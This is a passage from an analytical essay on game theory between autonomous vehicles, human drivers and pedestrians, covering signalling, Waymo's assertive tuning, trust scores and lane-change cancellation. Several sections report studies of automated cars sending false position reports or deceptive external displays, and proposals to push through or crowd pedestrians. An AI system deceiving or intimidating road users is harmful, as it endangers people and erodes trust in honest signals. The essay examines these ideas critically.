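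This advantage depends partly on the simulation's rules. A main-lane vehicle can block a car that indicates, but can only follow or tailgate one that cuts in without warning. A lane change in the model takes five seconds and drivers react within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so a real driver would often have time to close the gap. At the midpoints of the simulated speed ranges, the main-lane vehicle travels at 13 metres per second and the joining one at 7. In the four seconds left after a one-second reaction, the main-lane vehicle gains 24 metres without accelerating. If it could block at that point, more attempts would end badly, in a retreat or a crash, so the published gain from surprise is probably too high.

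Optional signalling also changes more than one thing at once, because the joining vehicle may choose not to signal, moves first and can change its decision. A version in which the vehicle signalled and began to move at the same moment would separate the value of surprise from the value of moving first.

This game allows only the joining vehicle to hide anything, but main-lane drivers could do the same, for example by avoiding eye contact to seem distracted. Joining vehicles would then have to rely on the average rates. The 2024 results suggest this would hurt both sides. When little information was available, removing the main-lane vehicle's signals increased its own average loss by 13% and the joining vehicle's by 17%.

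If every joining vehicle cut in without warning, drivers would probably come to expect it and leave smaller gaps. The simulation cannot show this effect, because its vehicles meet only once. It also has only two vehicles, so it cannot show what happens on a three-lane road when cars from the left and right lanes may head for the same gap, and their indicators may be the only warning either gets.

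*Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) reports a similar result at a junction, which points to the same explanation. In its simulations, four vehicles can get through faster when one is selfish and three are highly considerate. The selfish vehicle forces its way through, which leaves the other three with an easier problem to solve. The selfish vehicle helps because its behaviour is different and predictable. In another run, an irrational vehicle entered the junction and suddenly stopped, which led another vehicle to conclude that it could enter too.

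### Lying about who is ahead

A vehicle that stays silent leaves the other driver to guess, whereas a false radio message can make the other vehicle act on false information. In *Deception for Advantage in Connected and Automated Vehicle Decision-Making Games*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this with two connected autonomous cars at a junction without lights.

Both cars travel at 40 km/h. Each is 5 metres long and each road is 10 metres wide, so the cars conflict if their distances from the junction differ by less than 15 metres. On reaching a fixed point before the junction, each car decides whether to pass or yield. Each loses the equivalent of 10,000 seconds if both pass and 2 seconds if both yield.

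With perfect sensors, the leading car decides first. It passes because it can predict that the other car will choose a short wait over a crash. This is another first-mover advantage, but here it produces first-come, first-served order, which also minimizes total delay.

When the cars are almost level, sensor error makes it uncertain which is ahead. Because a crash is so harmful, a chance of about one in 7,000 that the other car has already decided to pass is enough to create further equilibria. In one, the leading car yields when in doubt and the following car passes. In another, both choose partly at random. Li and colleagues expect leading cars to be cautious and yield. Sharing measurements by radio reduces the uncertainty, because averaging two independent measurements cuts a typical error from 10 centimetres to 7.

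The following car can exploit this exchange by reporting that it has already decided to pass, which becomes true if the leading car believes it and yields. It can also report a false position, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary sensor error. The table gives the delays, calculated from the model's formulas, when a false report reverses the order.

| Distance between the cars | 1 m | 5 m | 10 m |
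|---|---|---|---|
| **Following car's wait if it is honest** | 1.26 s | 0.90 s | 0.45 s |
| **Leading car's wait if the lie works** | 1.44 s | 1.80 s | 2.25 s |
| **Extra delay for the pair** | 0.18 s | 0.90 s | 1.80 s |

At 10 metres, the following car saves less than half a second and costs the other more than two.

Li and colleagues simulated two cars in which the following car misreported its position by 20 centimetres. The leading car yielded over a wider range of distances than when the following car reported its position honestly. Collisions also became more likely when the cars were about 15 metres apart, the distance at which both can only just pass. The researchers conclude that deception can leave traffic worse off than if the cars had no radios.

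The time lost to this false report must be small. If the leading car averages the false position with its own measurement, its estimate shifts by 10 centimetres, which can reverse the order only when the cars are within about 40 centimetres of level. If the order does reverse, the car that sent the false position saves about 1.3 seconds, but the two cars together lose less than a tenth of a second. The added risk of collision is more worrying, although the simulation used only 30 random trials for each uncertain scenario, too few to measure a rare event well.

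The lies would also stop working. Li and colleagues expect every following car to lie and other cars' trust in messages to fall to zero as a result, leaving each car to rely on its own sensors. The harm should then be no greater than if the cars had no radios. The lasting damage would be the loss of honest messages that could have helped both cars.

### Making lies visible or useless

Li and colleagues propose that connected vehicles verify messages, learn to recognise uncooperative vehicles and use control software that copes with false data, but they do not test any of these proposals.

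Checking positions looks feasible if someone can collect reports from many encounters. A single false report that is off by 20 centimetres is hard to spot when the sender's and receiver's measurements each have a typical error of 10 centimetres, because even an honest report will often differ from the receiver's measurement by 14. But the average difference over ten independent comparisons has a typical error of only 4.5 centimetres, so a constant bias of 20 would stand out. An authority would have to link the reports to one fleet, even though vehicles change the identity numbers they broadcast. It could then deter false reports with fines.

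A junction's rules can also remove the incentive to misreport. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) considers a manager that allocates crossing times to vehicles on a first-come, first-served basis. Each vehicle has private information about its earliest possible and preferred crossing times, and may gain by misreporting it. The paper works out the equilibria and describes an allocation rule under which no vehicle gains by doing so.

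Asking vehicles for less detailed reports is not enough to make the reports truthful. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (Sakai, 2026) analyses an operator that schedules vehicles through a bottleneck by asking each to choose an arrival slot. Without a toll, vehicles still have a reason to misstate their preferred time, however narrow the slots are. The toll helps make their answers truthful as well as manage demand.

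### False displays with good intentions

A lie might also protect the person who believes it. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, examined 484 encounters between a car turning left and an oncoming car going straight at a junction in Shanghai. They fitted a game-theoretic model to the recorded movements and asked what would happen if the oncoming car were autonomous and had an external display.

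In 40 encounters, or 8.3%, the model predicted that a false display would leave more time between the two cars. In 28 of these, the autonomous car would signal that it was yielding and then go first. The turning driver, expecting the other car to slow down and arrive later, would brake harder to pass behind it. In the other 12, the autonomous car would signal that it was going first and then yield, so that the driver hurried through.

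In encounters where the cars passed within three seconds of each other, the false signal increased the average time between them from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds when the autonomous car went first, and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds when it yielded. These gains are small, and the signal is dangerous because a driver who sees "I yield" may turn into the path of a car that is not yielding. The method avoids this only if it correctly predicts that the driver will wait anyway, and the fitted game's predictions were right about 83% of the time.

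The researchers then tested 24 people in a driving simulator. Among the 12 who did not know that a display might be deceptive, the average time between the cars was 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 with a truthful one and 3.40 with one that was sometimes deceptive. Most of the improvement therefore came with the truthful display, and a further 0.13 seconds among 12 people is weak evidence that deception helps.

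The researchers warned the other 12 that displays might be false. These drivers rated their trust in the truthful display at 5.2 out of 10, against 8.3 in the first group. The two cars also took longer to get through than with no display. So allowing false displays can make truthful ones less useful, even if no vehicle uses a false one. Liu, Sun and Tian themselves recommend that vehicles disclose their real intentions.

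### When true warnings raise accidents

Honest messages do not guarantee a good result if only some drivers receive them. *Information Design for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (Gould and Brown, 2023) models drivers who choose between careful and reckless driving. A careful driver on a clear road loses 1 for needless caution, while a reckless driver who meets an accident loses a larger amount, *r*. Reckless driving is therefore the better choice when the chance of an accident is below 1/(1 + *r*).

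In one example, *r* is 20, so the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The chance of an accident is 10% if everyone drives carefully and rises as more people drive recklessly. Ninety percent of cars have radios that can warn drivers of accidents. The radios detect 72% of accidents, and when there is no accident, they give a false alarm 9% of the time.

Without warnings, the 10% risk is above the threshold, so everyone drives carefully. With warnings, a connected driver who gets none can infer that the risk is only 3.3%, which makes reckless driving worthwhile. More drivers then drive recklessly, until accidents are common enough to raise the risk for a connected driver who gets no warning to 4.8%. By then, the overall chance of an accident has risen from 10% to 14%.

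Warning drivers of some accidents can raise the risk even without false alarms, from 25% to 33% in another example. Gould and Brown prove that the policy with the fewest accidents is always either to give drivers every warning or to give them none. That policy may not be the best overall, because drivers also value the time they save by driving faster.

Liu, Brown and Paarporn (2026) later corrected the model in *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety*. The original version calculated accident risk from the average number of reckless drivers across moments with and without a warning. The corrected version calculates the risk separately for moments with and without a warning, then averages the two. Both versions give the same results if risk rises in a straight line with the number of reckless drivers, as it does in both examples above.

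In the corrected model, equipping more cars with radios can still raise accidents if the system passes on a fixed share of warnings, but never if the operator chooses the best policy for each level of adoption. Warnings can reduce accidents only if *r*, the number of times worse a crash is than needless caution, is less than (1 − the risk when all drive carefully) / (the risk when all drive recklessly). If those risks are 0.1% and 1%, a crash must be less than about 100 times as bad as needless caution. For more serious crashes, the best policy in the model is to send no warnings.

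That advice depends on drivers responding to silence by taking more risks, and neither paper tests whether people do. An operator can program its cars not to respond that way. Doing so also matters for signals of intent, because a connected car that receives no claim to a gap might treat the gap as free while a car without a radio is heading for it.

### When private gain and general benefit part

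Pushing ahead can help everyone when nothing else decides who goes first, but only if few vehicles do it. Suppose some vehicles always push ahead, while the rest yield to them and stop for each other. When two vehicles both go, each loses 20 seconds braking and backing up, as in the low-speed version of the game of chicken. The table gives average losses in seconds.

| Share of vehicles that push in | 0% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
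|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A vehicle that pushes in** | – | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| **A vehicle that yields** | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| **All vehicles** | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The average loss is lowest when about 16% of vehicles push in. A vehicle still gains by pushing in until the share reaches about 23%, so between those points, each additional vehicle that does so gains but raises the average loss. If both vehicles obeyed a coin toss, the average loss would fall to 1.5 seconds, far below any value in the table.

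At the junction studied by Li and colleagues, the order of arrival already decides which car goes first, and lying about it can only add to the total delay. Suppose cars from two companies regularly meet there 5 metres apart, and each company's car is ahead half the time. If both companies report honestly, each loses 0.45 seconds per meeting on average. If only one lies and the other believes it, the liar loses nothing and the honest company loses 1.35 seconds. If both lie successfully, each loses 0.90 seconds.

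Each company therefore saves time by lying, whatever the other does, but when both lie, each loses twice as much time as if both had been honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in a game of chicken, neither side has a reason to back down when the other is aggressive. Both companies would gain from a system that checked their position reports, provided it delayed each of them by less than 0.45 seconds per meeting.

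## Whether others take advantage of a vehicle that always yields

A false position report works only on a car that yields when in doubt. If a car always yields, anyone who knows its policy can go first every time without sending a false report.

Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, made the best-known version of this argument in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which treats a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk as players in a game of chicken. When a person is driving, the pedestrian usually yields, even with the right of way, because the driver may be distracted or drunk. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, when he put a self-driving car into the model, the pedestrian went first.

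Suppose a pedestrian loses 10 seconds by waiting, and being hit counts as a loss of ten million seconds, about four months. Stepping out is then worthwhile if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. If one driver in a thousand is looking at a phone, the pedestrian should stay on the kerb. An autonomous car can make stepping out worthwhile without being perfect, but it needs room to stop, as Millard-Ball points out.

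Whether people are exploiting a vehicle that always yields depends on who has priority. A person who steps onto a crosswalk in front of a robotaxi may only be using a right that human drivers tend to ignore. The complaint is stronger when somebody pushes in front of a car that has priority. Millard-Ball expects autonomous cars to be slow in dense city centres, and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. Planners could respond with fences and fines for jaywalking, or with streets designed for pedestrians. Operators would dislike streets designed for pedestrians much more than many residents would.

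### Sequential chicken

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned the approach to a crossing into a series of small games, which they call sequential chicken. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, explain how it works:

1. The model divides each player's path into squares and time into turns.
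2. On every turn, both players choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They cannot stop, swerve or send any other signal.
3. If only one slows down, the other gets ahead and goes first.
4. If neither gets ahead before the paths cross, they collide.

The solution works backwards from the end. The value of each position comes from a two-by-two game whose entries are the values of the possible next positions.

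A simplified version shows the pattern. It keeps the earlier losses of 3 seconds for yielding alone and 1,000 each for a collision. If both players make the same choice, they stay level and play again one turn closer. Let *V* be the expected loss if they are still level after this turn, and *p* the chance that the other player slows. Slowing then loses 3(1 − *p*) + *Vp* on average, and going fast loses *V*(1 − *p*). Setting the two equal gives

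*p* = (*V* − 3) / (2*V* − 3).

| Turns left | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of slowing on this turn** | 18% | 32% | 41% | 48% | 49% | 50% |

The players are unlikely to yield at first and become more likely to as they get closer. With ten turns, about one meeting in 600 ends in a collision. Fox and colleagues also conclude that the best strategy for both sides must leave some chance of a collision. Camara and Fox argue that without that chance, pedestrians would always go first and a car on a busy street would never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

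In the simplified version, however, the threat leaves both players worse off than if the car always yielded. Each player loses 3.1 seconds per meeting on average, including the rare collisions, whereas a car that always yields loses 3 seconds and the person it yields to loses nothing. The car gets through first in half of the meetings, but the collisions cancel out all the time it saves. Adding turns doesn't help, because the average loss never falls below the 3 seconds lost by yielding.

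The conclusion also depends on what the model leaves out, such as the ability of real cars and pedestrians to stop. Fox and colleagues limit their result to cases where position is the only signal of intent, and suggest that other signals could reduce the risk. A priority rule that both sides follow would remove the need for a threat.

### Closeness as a milder penalty

Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions undesirable and unethical. They note that the equations still work if a vehicle imposes a smaller penalty more often, and mention horns and jets of water as options under discussion. They propose making pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by driving close to them. The idea draws on proxemics, the study of personal space, which puts the edge of the "personal" zone at about 1.2 metres.

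The penalty would have to occur often to have an effect. In the simplified game, if each side would accept a 20-second delay to avoid an uncomfortably close pass, such passes occur in about one in 12 meetings.

The car would also have to cause discomfort where a person depends on its brakes. Camara and Fox define a "trust zone", in which a pedestrian can no longer get out of the way but the car can still stop. If the car is 2 metres wide and brakes hard after half a second, and the person walks at 1.4 metres per second, the trust zone is about 9 to 12 metres away at 30 km/h. At 5 km/h, it is 0.8 to 2 metres away. Entering this zone to cause discomfort is safe only if the car's brakes and sensors work and its estimate of the person's movement is right. An error at walking pace might cause a bruise, but one at 30 km/h could kill, so the proposal makes sense only at very low speeds.

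In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the first test of sequential chicken with a real vehicle, a converted mobility scooter. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and carried an operator who could cut its power. Participants had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion.

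People became more likely to yield as they approached, roughly as the model predicts. The best fit implied that they treated a "collision" as a loss of only 3 seconds, while the vehicle's software used 100. Soni and Fox suggest that participants wanted to avoid closeness as well as contact, or trusted the operator to step in. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, but this figure means little because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close.

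The operator made three emergency stops. The participants involved said that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive if there had been no operator. Three people are a tiny sample, but their behaviour matches what the freezing argument predicts when people know that a vehicle will stop.

It is doubtful that the public would accept vehicles that push through pedestrians. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales asked whether software should ever "edge through" pedestrians, putting anyone who did not move at some risk of injury. Of 125 respondents, about 60 were strongly against and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. Charles Fox, one of the creators of sequential chicken, gave the strongest support. The driving-software company Wayve thought edging through was likely to be necessary in most city centres.

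The respondents chose to answer a consultation, so the numbers do not measure public opinion. The question also mentioned injury, and some respondents who rejected it might accept a car that creeps forward but always stops before contact. Apollo Vehicle Safety drew that distinction in its response.

The best objection to the milder version is that it could penalise disabled people who are not trying to take advantage of the car. A blind person may not notice the car approaching, and someone in a wheelchair may notice but be unable to move away quickly. The Freight Transport Association suggested edging forward only when pedestrians are already moving, which would help, though a slow walker could still have trouble getting clear.

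### The duty to brake even with priority

The opposing view is that a vehicle must avoid a crash whenever it can, whoever is in the wrong. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, includes this requirement. Under its rules, right of way is given, not taken, and a vehicle must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

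The model assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates for the length of its response time and then brakes more gently. A following distance is safe if the cars would not touch even in this worst case.

Suppose a car doing 52 km/h cuts in ahead of a robotaxi doing 45 km/h. With a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 16 metres. If the car leaves only 8 metres, its driver is to blame for the danger, but the robotaxi still has to slow down until it has restored a safe distance.

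A driver who knows that a vehicle will always yield to avoid a collision can cut in at will. The rules forbid the vehicle from making the threat in sequential chicken, because it may never choose a collision that it could avoid, but they do not require it to wait for everyone. A robotaxi with priority may keep going while others have ample room to stop, and it may pull into a gap that is long enough. This limit seems right because it permits a good deal of assertive driving and leaves the vehicle open to exploitation only by people willing to create a danger themselves.

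### How people treat cautious vehicles

The largest comparison from real roads suggests that drivers leave autonomous cars less room than human-driven ones. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched nearly 26,000 short recordings made by Waymo vehicles for drivers who changed lanes just ahead of another car.

| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
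|---|---|---|
| **Cut-ins found** | 706 | 3,172 |
| **Median gap** | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| **Gaps under 5 m** | 9% | 14% |
| **Gaps of 5 to 10 m** | 59% | 37% |
| **Median speed advantage of the car cutting in** | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

When Alhuraish and colleagues compared cars travelling at similar speeds, the median gap was still shorter ahead of Waymos (7.5 metres against 9.3). But the very shortest gaps were rarer ahead of Waymos, which is hard to explain if drivers were simply taking advantage of them.

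Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the larger speed difference as a sign of exploitation, since drivers seem to expect the Waymo to make room. But it may mean the opposite, because the car cutting in is ahead of the Waymo and moving faster, so the gap is growing. At the median speeds, two seconds after cutting in, the car would be almost as far ahead of a Waymo (11.4 metres) as of a human driver (11.7 metres).

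The published figures are also inconsistent. The median smallest distance during a cut-in ahead of a Waymo is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap at entry. Entry is part of the cut-in, so the smallest distance cannot exceed the gap at entry, and at least one of the two measures is not what its definition suggests.

Even if the reported gaps are accurate, their cause is unclear. Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo, or they may correctly judge that it brakes reliably and needs less room. Alhuraish and colleagues add that the Waymo tends to leave a long space ahead, which may itself create the openings. The dataset dates from 2021, so it cannot show how drivers treat today's more assertive Waymos.

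In a field experiment by Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), drivers accepted shorter gaps around an automated vehicle and followed it more closely, which the researchers attributed to its defensive driving. Two other studies also found that people follow automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. Following closely is weak evidence that drivers take advantage of a vehicle that yields, because the car in front doesn't yield anything to the car behind.

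An online game shows cause and effect more clearly. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had people meet a self-driving car at a one-lane bridge 20 times. The car that started closer had priority. Players earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. If a player drove onto the bridge out of turn, the cautious self-driving car backed off.

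For 18 players, the car was always cautious. For another 37, it retaliated if the player pushed in, holding the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round and leaving the player with at most 2 cents. Based on the published payoffs, pushing in gained the player about 2 cents, and the retaliation then cost them at least 8.

| | Always cautious | Retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| **Players who pushed in at least once** | 16 of 18 | 31 of 37 |
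| **Of those, players who did it again** | 16 | 17 |

Nearly all players took advantage of the cautious car once they discovered they could, and all who did so did it again. Only 32% of that group rated their own driving as fair. The retaliating car also honked, so the horn may explain some of its effect, though players' comments suggest that losing money mattered more.

The game probably exaggerates how often people would push in on a real road. Players earned money only for speed, could not get hurt and faced no angry passengers or police. The retaliation would also be hard to copy on real roads. A driver who pushes in front of a robotaxi may never meet it again, and blocking a real bridge for 18 seconds would delay everyone in the queue. A large fleet could recognise repeat offenders across its cars, but Camara and Fox warn that modelling individual pedestrians in Europe would require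 their consent under data protection law.

Camara and Fox also cite a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model as evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of cautious vehicles. The questionnaire records only what people say they would do, and the model's results follow from its author's assumptions, so neither adds much to the evidence from the bridge game.

Anecdotes are even weaker evidence. In September 2026, a man repeatedly jumped in front of a Cybercab, evidently trusting it to stop, but one case doesn't show how many people would do the same on their way to work.

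### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

By late 2025, Waymo had concluded that its cars were too passive. Chris Ludwick, its senior director of product management, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive vehicles become disruptive.

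Ludwick's reason differs slightly from the freezing argument. A hesitant car holds up the traffic behind it, so greater assertiveness could be worthwhile even if nobody took advantage of the car's caution.

A pedestrian named Schreiber told the Journal that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it on a crosswalk. The car had let him go first, so his complaint is about how little room it left him afterwards. KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with the Journal's reporter, attributes abrupt lane changes, illegal U-turns and risky manoeuvres to the same change in programming. Illegal U-turns save passengers time but don't stop others from taking advantage of the car.

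Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a more serious case that followed on 6 November 2026. Highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco while they cleared debris. A driverless Waymo reached the stopped cars, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the Waymo returned to the stopped lane.

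California then barred Waymo from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* links the ban to robotaxis that drove through construction zones. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

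The car may have tried to pass the police because it failed to recognise what the patrol cars were doing, rather than because its software was assertive. A cautiously programmed car might also have tried to pass if it had misclassified them as slow traffic. The cause is similarly uncertain in the construction zones, since a car can enter a closed lane because it misinterprets the cones.

Waymo's safety record does not show whether more assertive driving made its cars more dangerous. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. That is strong evidence that the cars are safer than people on the roads it covers. But the analysis combines miles from before and after Waymo made its cars more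 assertive, and compares them only with human drivers. The assertive cars could be somewhat more dangerous than the earlier ones and still crash far less than people. Injury crash figures also don't measure whether other drivers stopped cutting in.

Waymo could test whether drivers take advantage of a more cautious vehicle by running cautious and assertive versions of its software at the same time, assigned at random to cars on the same streets. If drivers pushed in at 20% of contested gaps with the cautious version and 15% with the assertive one, about 900 encounters with each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Near misses and hard braking would take longer to compare, and injuries much longer. No such comparison appears to be public.

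### If every fleet learns to insist

Assertive driving that works against human drivers would work even better against another company's robotaxis if they always yield. Millard-Ball warned in 2016 that autonomous cars might cut in on each other because each could count on the other to brake, and that this could worsen congestion.

Suppose two companies' cars meet in the low-speed game described earlier, where a car gains by pushing in only while fewer than about 23% of the others do it. Company A then does best by always pushing in if company B's cars push in less often than that, and by always yielding if they push in more often.

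Two cautious companies therefore both have a reason to become more assertive. If each raises its share from nothing to 60%, the average loss rises from 5 seconds to 8.7, because their cars now block each other in 36% of meetings. Either company could then cut its loss to 3.8 seconds by always yielding, but its rival could respond by always insisting and lose nothing, so each would rather wait for the other to yield. The company that first convinces others that its software will not yield gains a first-mover advantage for its whole fleet.

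Commercial interest in such tuning already existed in 2019. Fox told the law commissions that, in informal conversations, a carmaker known for its assertive and masculine brand had shown interest in matching its vehicles' behaviour in these games to its image. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, feared that manufacturers would compete by making vehicles that cut in more aggressively. Camara and Fox see a similar arms race in the size of cars, since heavy vehicles encourage others to yield, until those others buy heavy vehicles too.

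Pedestrians cannot join this race, and they may not tell the companies in it apart. If one brand's cars become pushy, people may start to yield to every robotaxi, and the cautious brands would get some of the benefit. If one brand always stops, people may make the much more dangerous mistake of stepping out in front of another brand's car that predicts they will wait.

The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales suggested adding rules to Britain's Highway Code for when two automated vehicles meet in the kind of conflict that human drivers settle informally. The rules would decide which vehicle goes first, as a traffic light does, but a company could still try to get priority every time by convincing its rivals that its cars ignore the rules. Regulators would therefore have to check how the software behaves when the rules require it to yield, as well as how often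 the cars crash.

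## How a vehicle should respond when a signal is not followed

Some signals will fail even if regulators inspect every fleet's software. A car that has signalled that it will yield may keep going, and one that has claimed a gap may stop in it. The other vehicle must first avoid a crash, whoever is at fault. Its response after that should depend on why the signal failed.

| Cause | Example | Most useful response |
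|---|---|---|
| Changed traffic | A car agrees to open a gap, then has to brake for a lorry | Cancel and try again |
| Error | A display comes on but the car does not slow | Rely on movement until someone repairs the fault |
| Misreading | A driver takes "I am coming through" for "go ahead" | Agree on one meaning for the signal |
| Bluff | A car edges forward to win a gap, but means to stop if nobody yields | Make bluffing unprofitable |
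| Malice | Someone broadcasts a vehicle that does not exist | Exclude the sender |

Bluffing and malice both involve deception, but they call for different remedies. In *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service*, written for the chipmaker Qualcomm, Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2022) assess the security of J3186, the American standard for manoeuvre messages. They note that an attacker who wants some personal benefit is more predictable than one who only wants to do harm and ignores the consequences. A fine can deter a company that bluffs to save time, but it probably won't deter a vandal.

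There is little evidence on how common each cause is. In the motorway simulation described earlier, nearly all failed agreements failed because traffic had changed. The simulated cars could not bluff, so the result does not show how common dishonesty is, but it does suggest that a system that treated every failure as a lie would often punish honest senders.

The receiving vehicle usually cannot tell at the time why a signal was not followed. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), a European technical specification, defines misbehaviour as sending false, misleading or unauthorised information, whether on purpose or not. This definition works for faults and deliberately false messages, but it does not clearly cover an intention that was accurately signalled but that traffic later made impossible to carry out.

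### How far to rely on a signal

In the game of chicken set out earlier, pulling out in one step is worthwhile only if the other vehicle's chance of failing to yield is below 0.5%. Suppose that 95% of senders fail to follow through 2% of the time, and the other 5% fail half the time. These figures, and those in the rest of this example, are illustrative. The chance that a stranger's signal fails is then

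0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 4.4%,

almost nine times the limit. Even a sender known to be reliable fails four times too often, so a good reputation alone would not make it safe to pull out.

The vehicle can wait a moment and watch for braking. Suppose it sees braking in 99% of the cases where the other vehicle does yield, and in 5% of the cases where it doesn't. Once it has seen braking, the chance of failure is

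(0.044 × 0.05) / (0.044 × 0.05 + 0.956 × 0.99) = 0.23%,

which is low enough to go. If no braking appears when it should, the chance of failure rises to 81%, and the vehicle should stay where it is.

This calculation assumes that vehicles rarely brake and then go anyway. If they did so in more than about 11% of failures, braking would no longer reduce the risk below 0.5%. A bluffing car loses almost no time by braking briefly, so brief braking should not count as confirmation. The receiver should wait until the other car has stopped or has slowed so much that it would gain little by going first.

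A roadside coordinator at a junction can apply similar reasoning to many connected vehicles. *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes a coordinator that gives each vehicle a trust score and can let the most trusted cross first, to encourage vehicles to earn trust quickly after they arrive. The coordinator also looks for uncooperative vehicles, such as one that crawls without an apparent reason to yield, and changes the crossing order to work around them.

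*Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Trust-Aware Robust Event-Triggered Control* (2024) describes how vehicles respond when another vehicle has a low trust score. Wherever paths cross, each vehicle must keep clear of the one just before it in the crossing order. If that one has a low score, the later vehicle must also keep clear of the one before that, and so on back to the first trusted vehicle. The later vehicle's own sensors can add further limits. These limits restrict its acceleration so that it stays a safe distance from the others, provided it starts at a safe distance.

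Keeping extra distance from a sender that does not follow its signal is sensible because it protects the vehicle whether the sender is faulty or dishonest. Letting vehicles cross in order of trust is harder to justify, because it makes a car with a poor sensor wait longer and gives a dishonest sender a reason to behave well until it has earned a good place in the queue.

### Calling off an agreement

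When two vehicles have agreed on a manoeuvre that can no longer work, they should end the agreement quickly. In the lane-change protocol described earlier, a failed attempt can tie up both cars for eight seconds. J3186 allows vehicles to cancel, for example because of a flat tyre, but leaves manufacturers to decide when and how. *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) presents the first complete design for cancellation.

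1. The car that asked for the gap keeps predicting the traffic around it. If it no longer has a reason to change lanes, it sends a Cancellation message every 100 milliseconds.
2. When the helper receives one, it abandons any braking it had planned and goes back to broadcasting its own intended path. It must send its next message within 100 milliseconds.
3. That message tells the first car that the agreement is over. If it never arrives, the first car stops sending at the original time limit.

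The quick reply prevents a problem that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues found in their earlier version. One car could leave an agreement while the other kept following it, because a car broadcasting its ordinary plan could take up to a second to send its next message.

They simulated cancellation on the same kind of motorway as before, with 10 to 40 vehicles per kilometre of lane. On average, unsuccessful attempts, including cancelled ones, lasted half as long. In medium and dense traffic, vehicles started 20% to 30% more attempts. Successful lane changes rose by 5% to 7% at 20 to 35 vehicles per kilometre of lane.

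However, many of the new attempts were also cancelled. The number of attempts that ran their course and failed fell to about a third, but the cancelled attempts outnumbered the failures that had occurred without cancellation. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues explain that a car's reason to change lanes can disappear and return within seconds as the traffic ahead changes. A car that cancels at once may therefore soon ask again. Requiring it to wait briefly before a new request might help, but they did not test this.

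Ending an attempt after four seconds instead of eight benefits the surrounding traffic more than the helper. The helper falls 7 metres behind instead of 15, a difference of about a quarter of a second at 120 km/h. The larger benefit is that both cars become available for other manoeuvres sooner.

Only the car that asked for the gap can send a Cancellation in this design. This is awkward for a helper that meets a hazard, but it also prevents a helper from cancelling while the other car is moving across. A design that lets helpers cancel should remove that option once the other vehicle has begun a movement it cannot safely reverse. After that point, the helper should break the agreement only to avoid a crash.

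### When both stop and then both start

Two cars on a narrow street may both stop, see that the other has stopped, set off together and stop again. If they run the same software, they can repeat this indefinitely. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* cites a computer science result showing that fixed rules alone cannot rule out this kind of deadlock. Its solution is to let a waiting vehicle set off with a probability of 0.25 at each step.

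If two vehicles do this independently, exactly one sets off in 37.5% of steps and both do in about 6%. So only one vehicle sets off in six out of seven steps where there is any movement.

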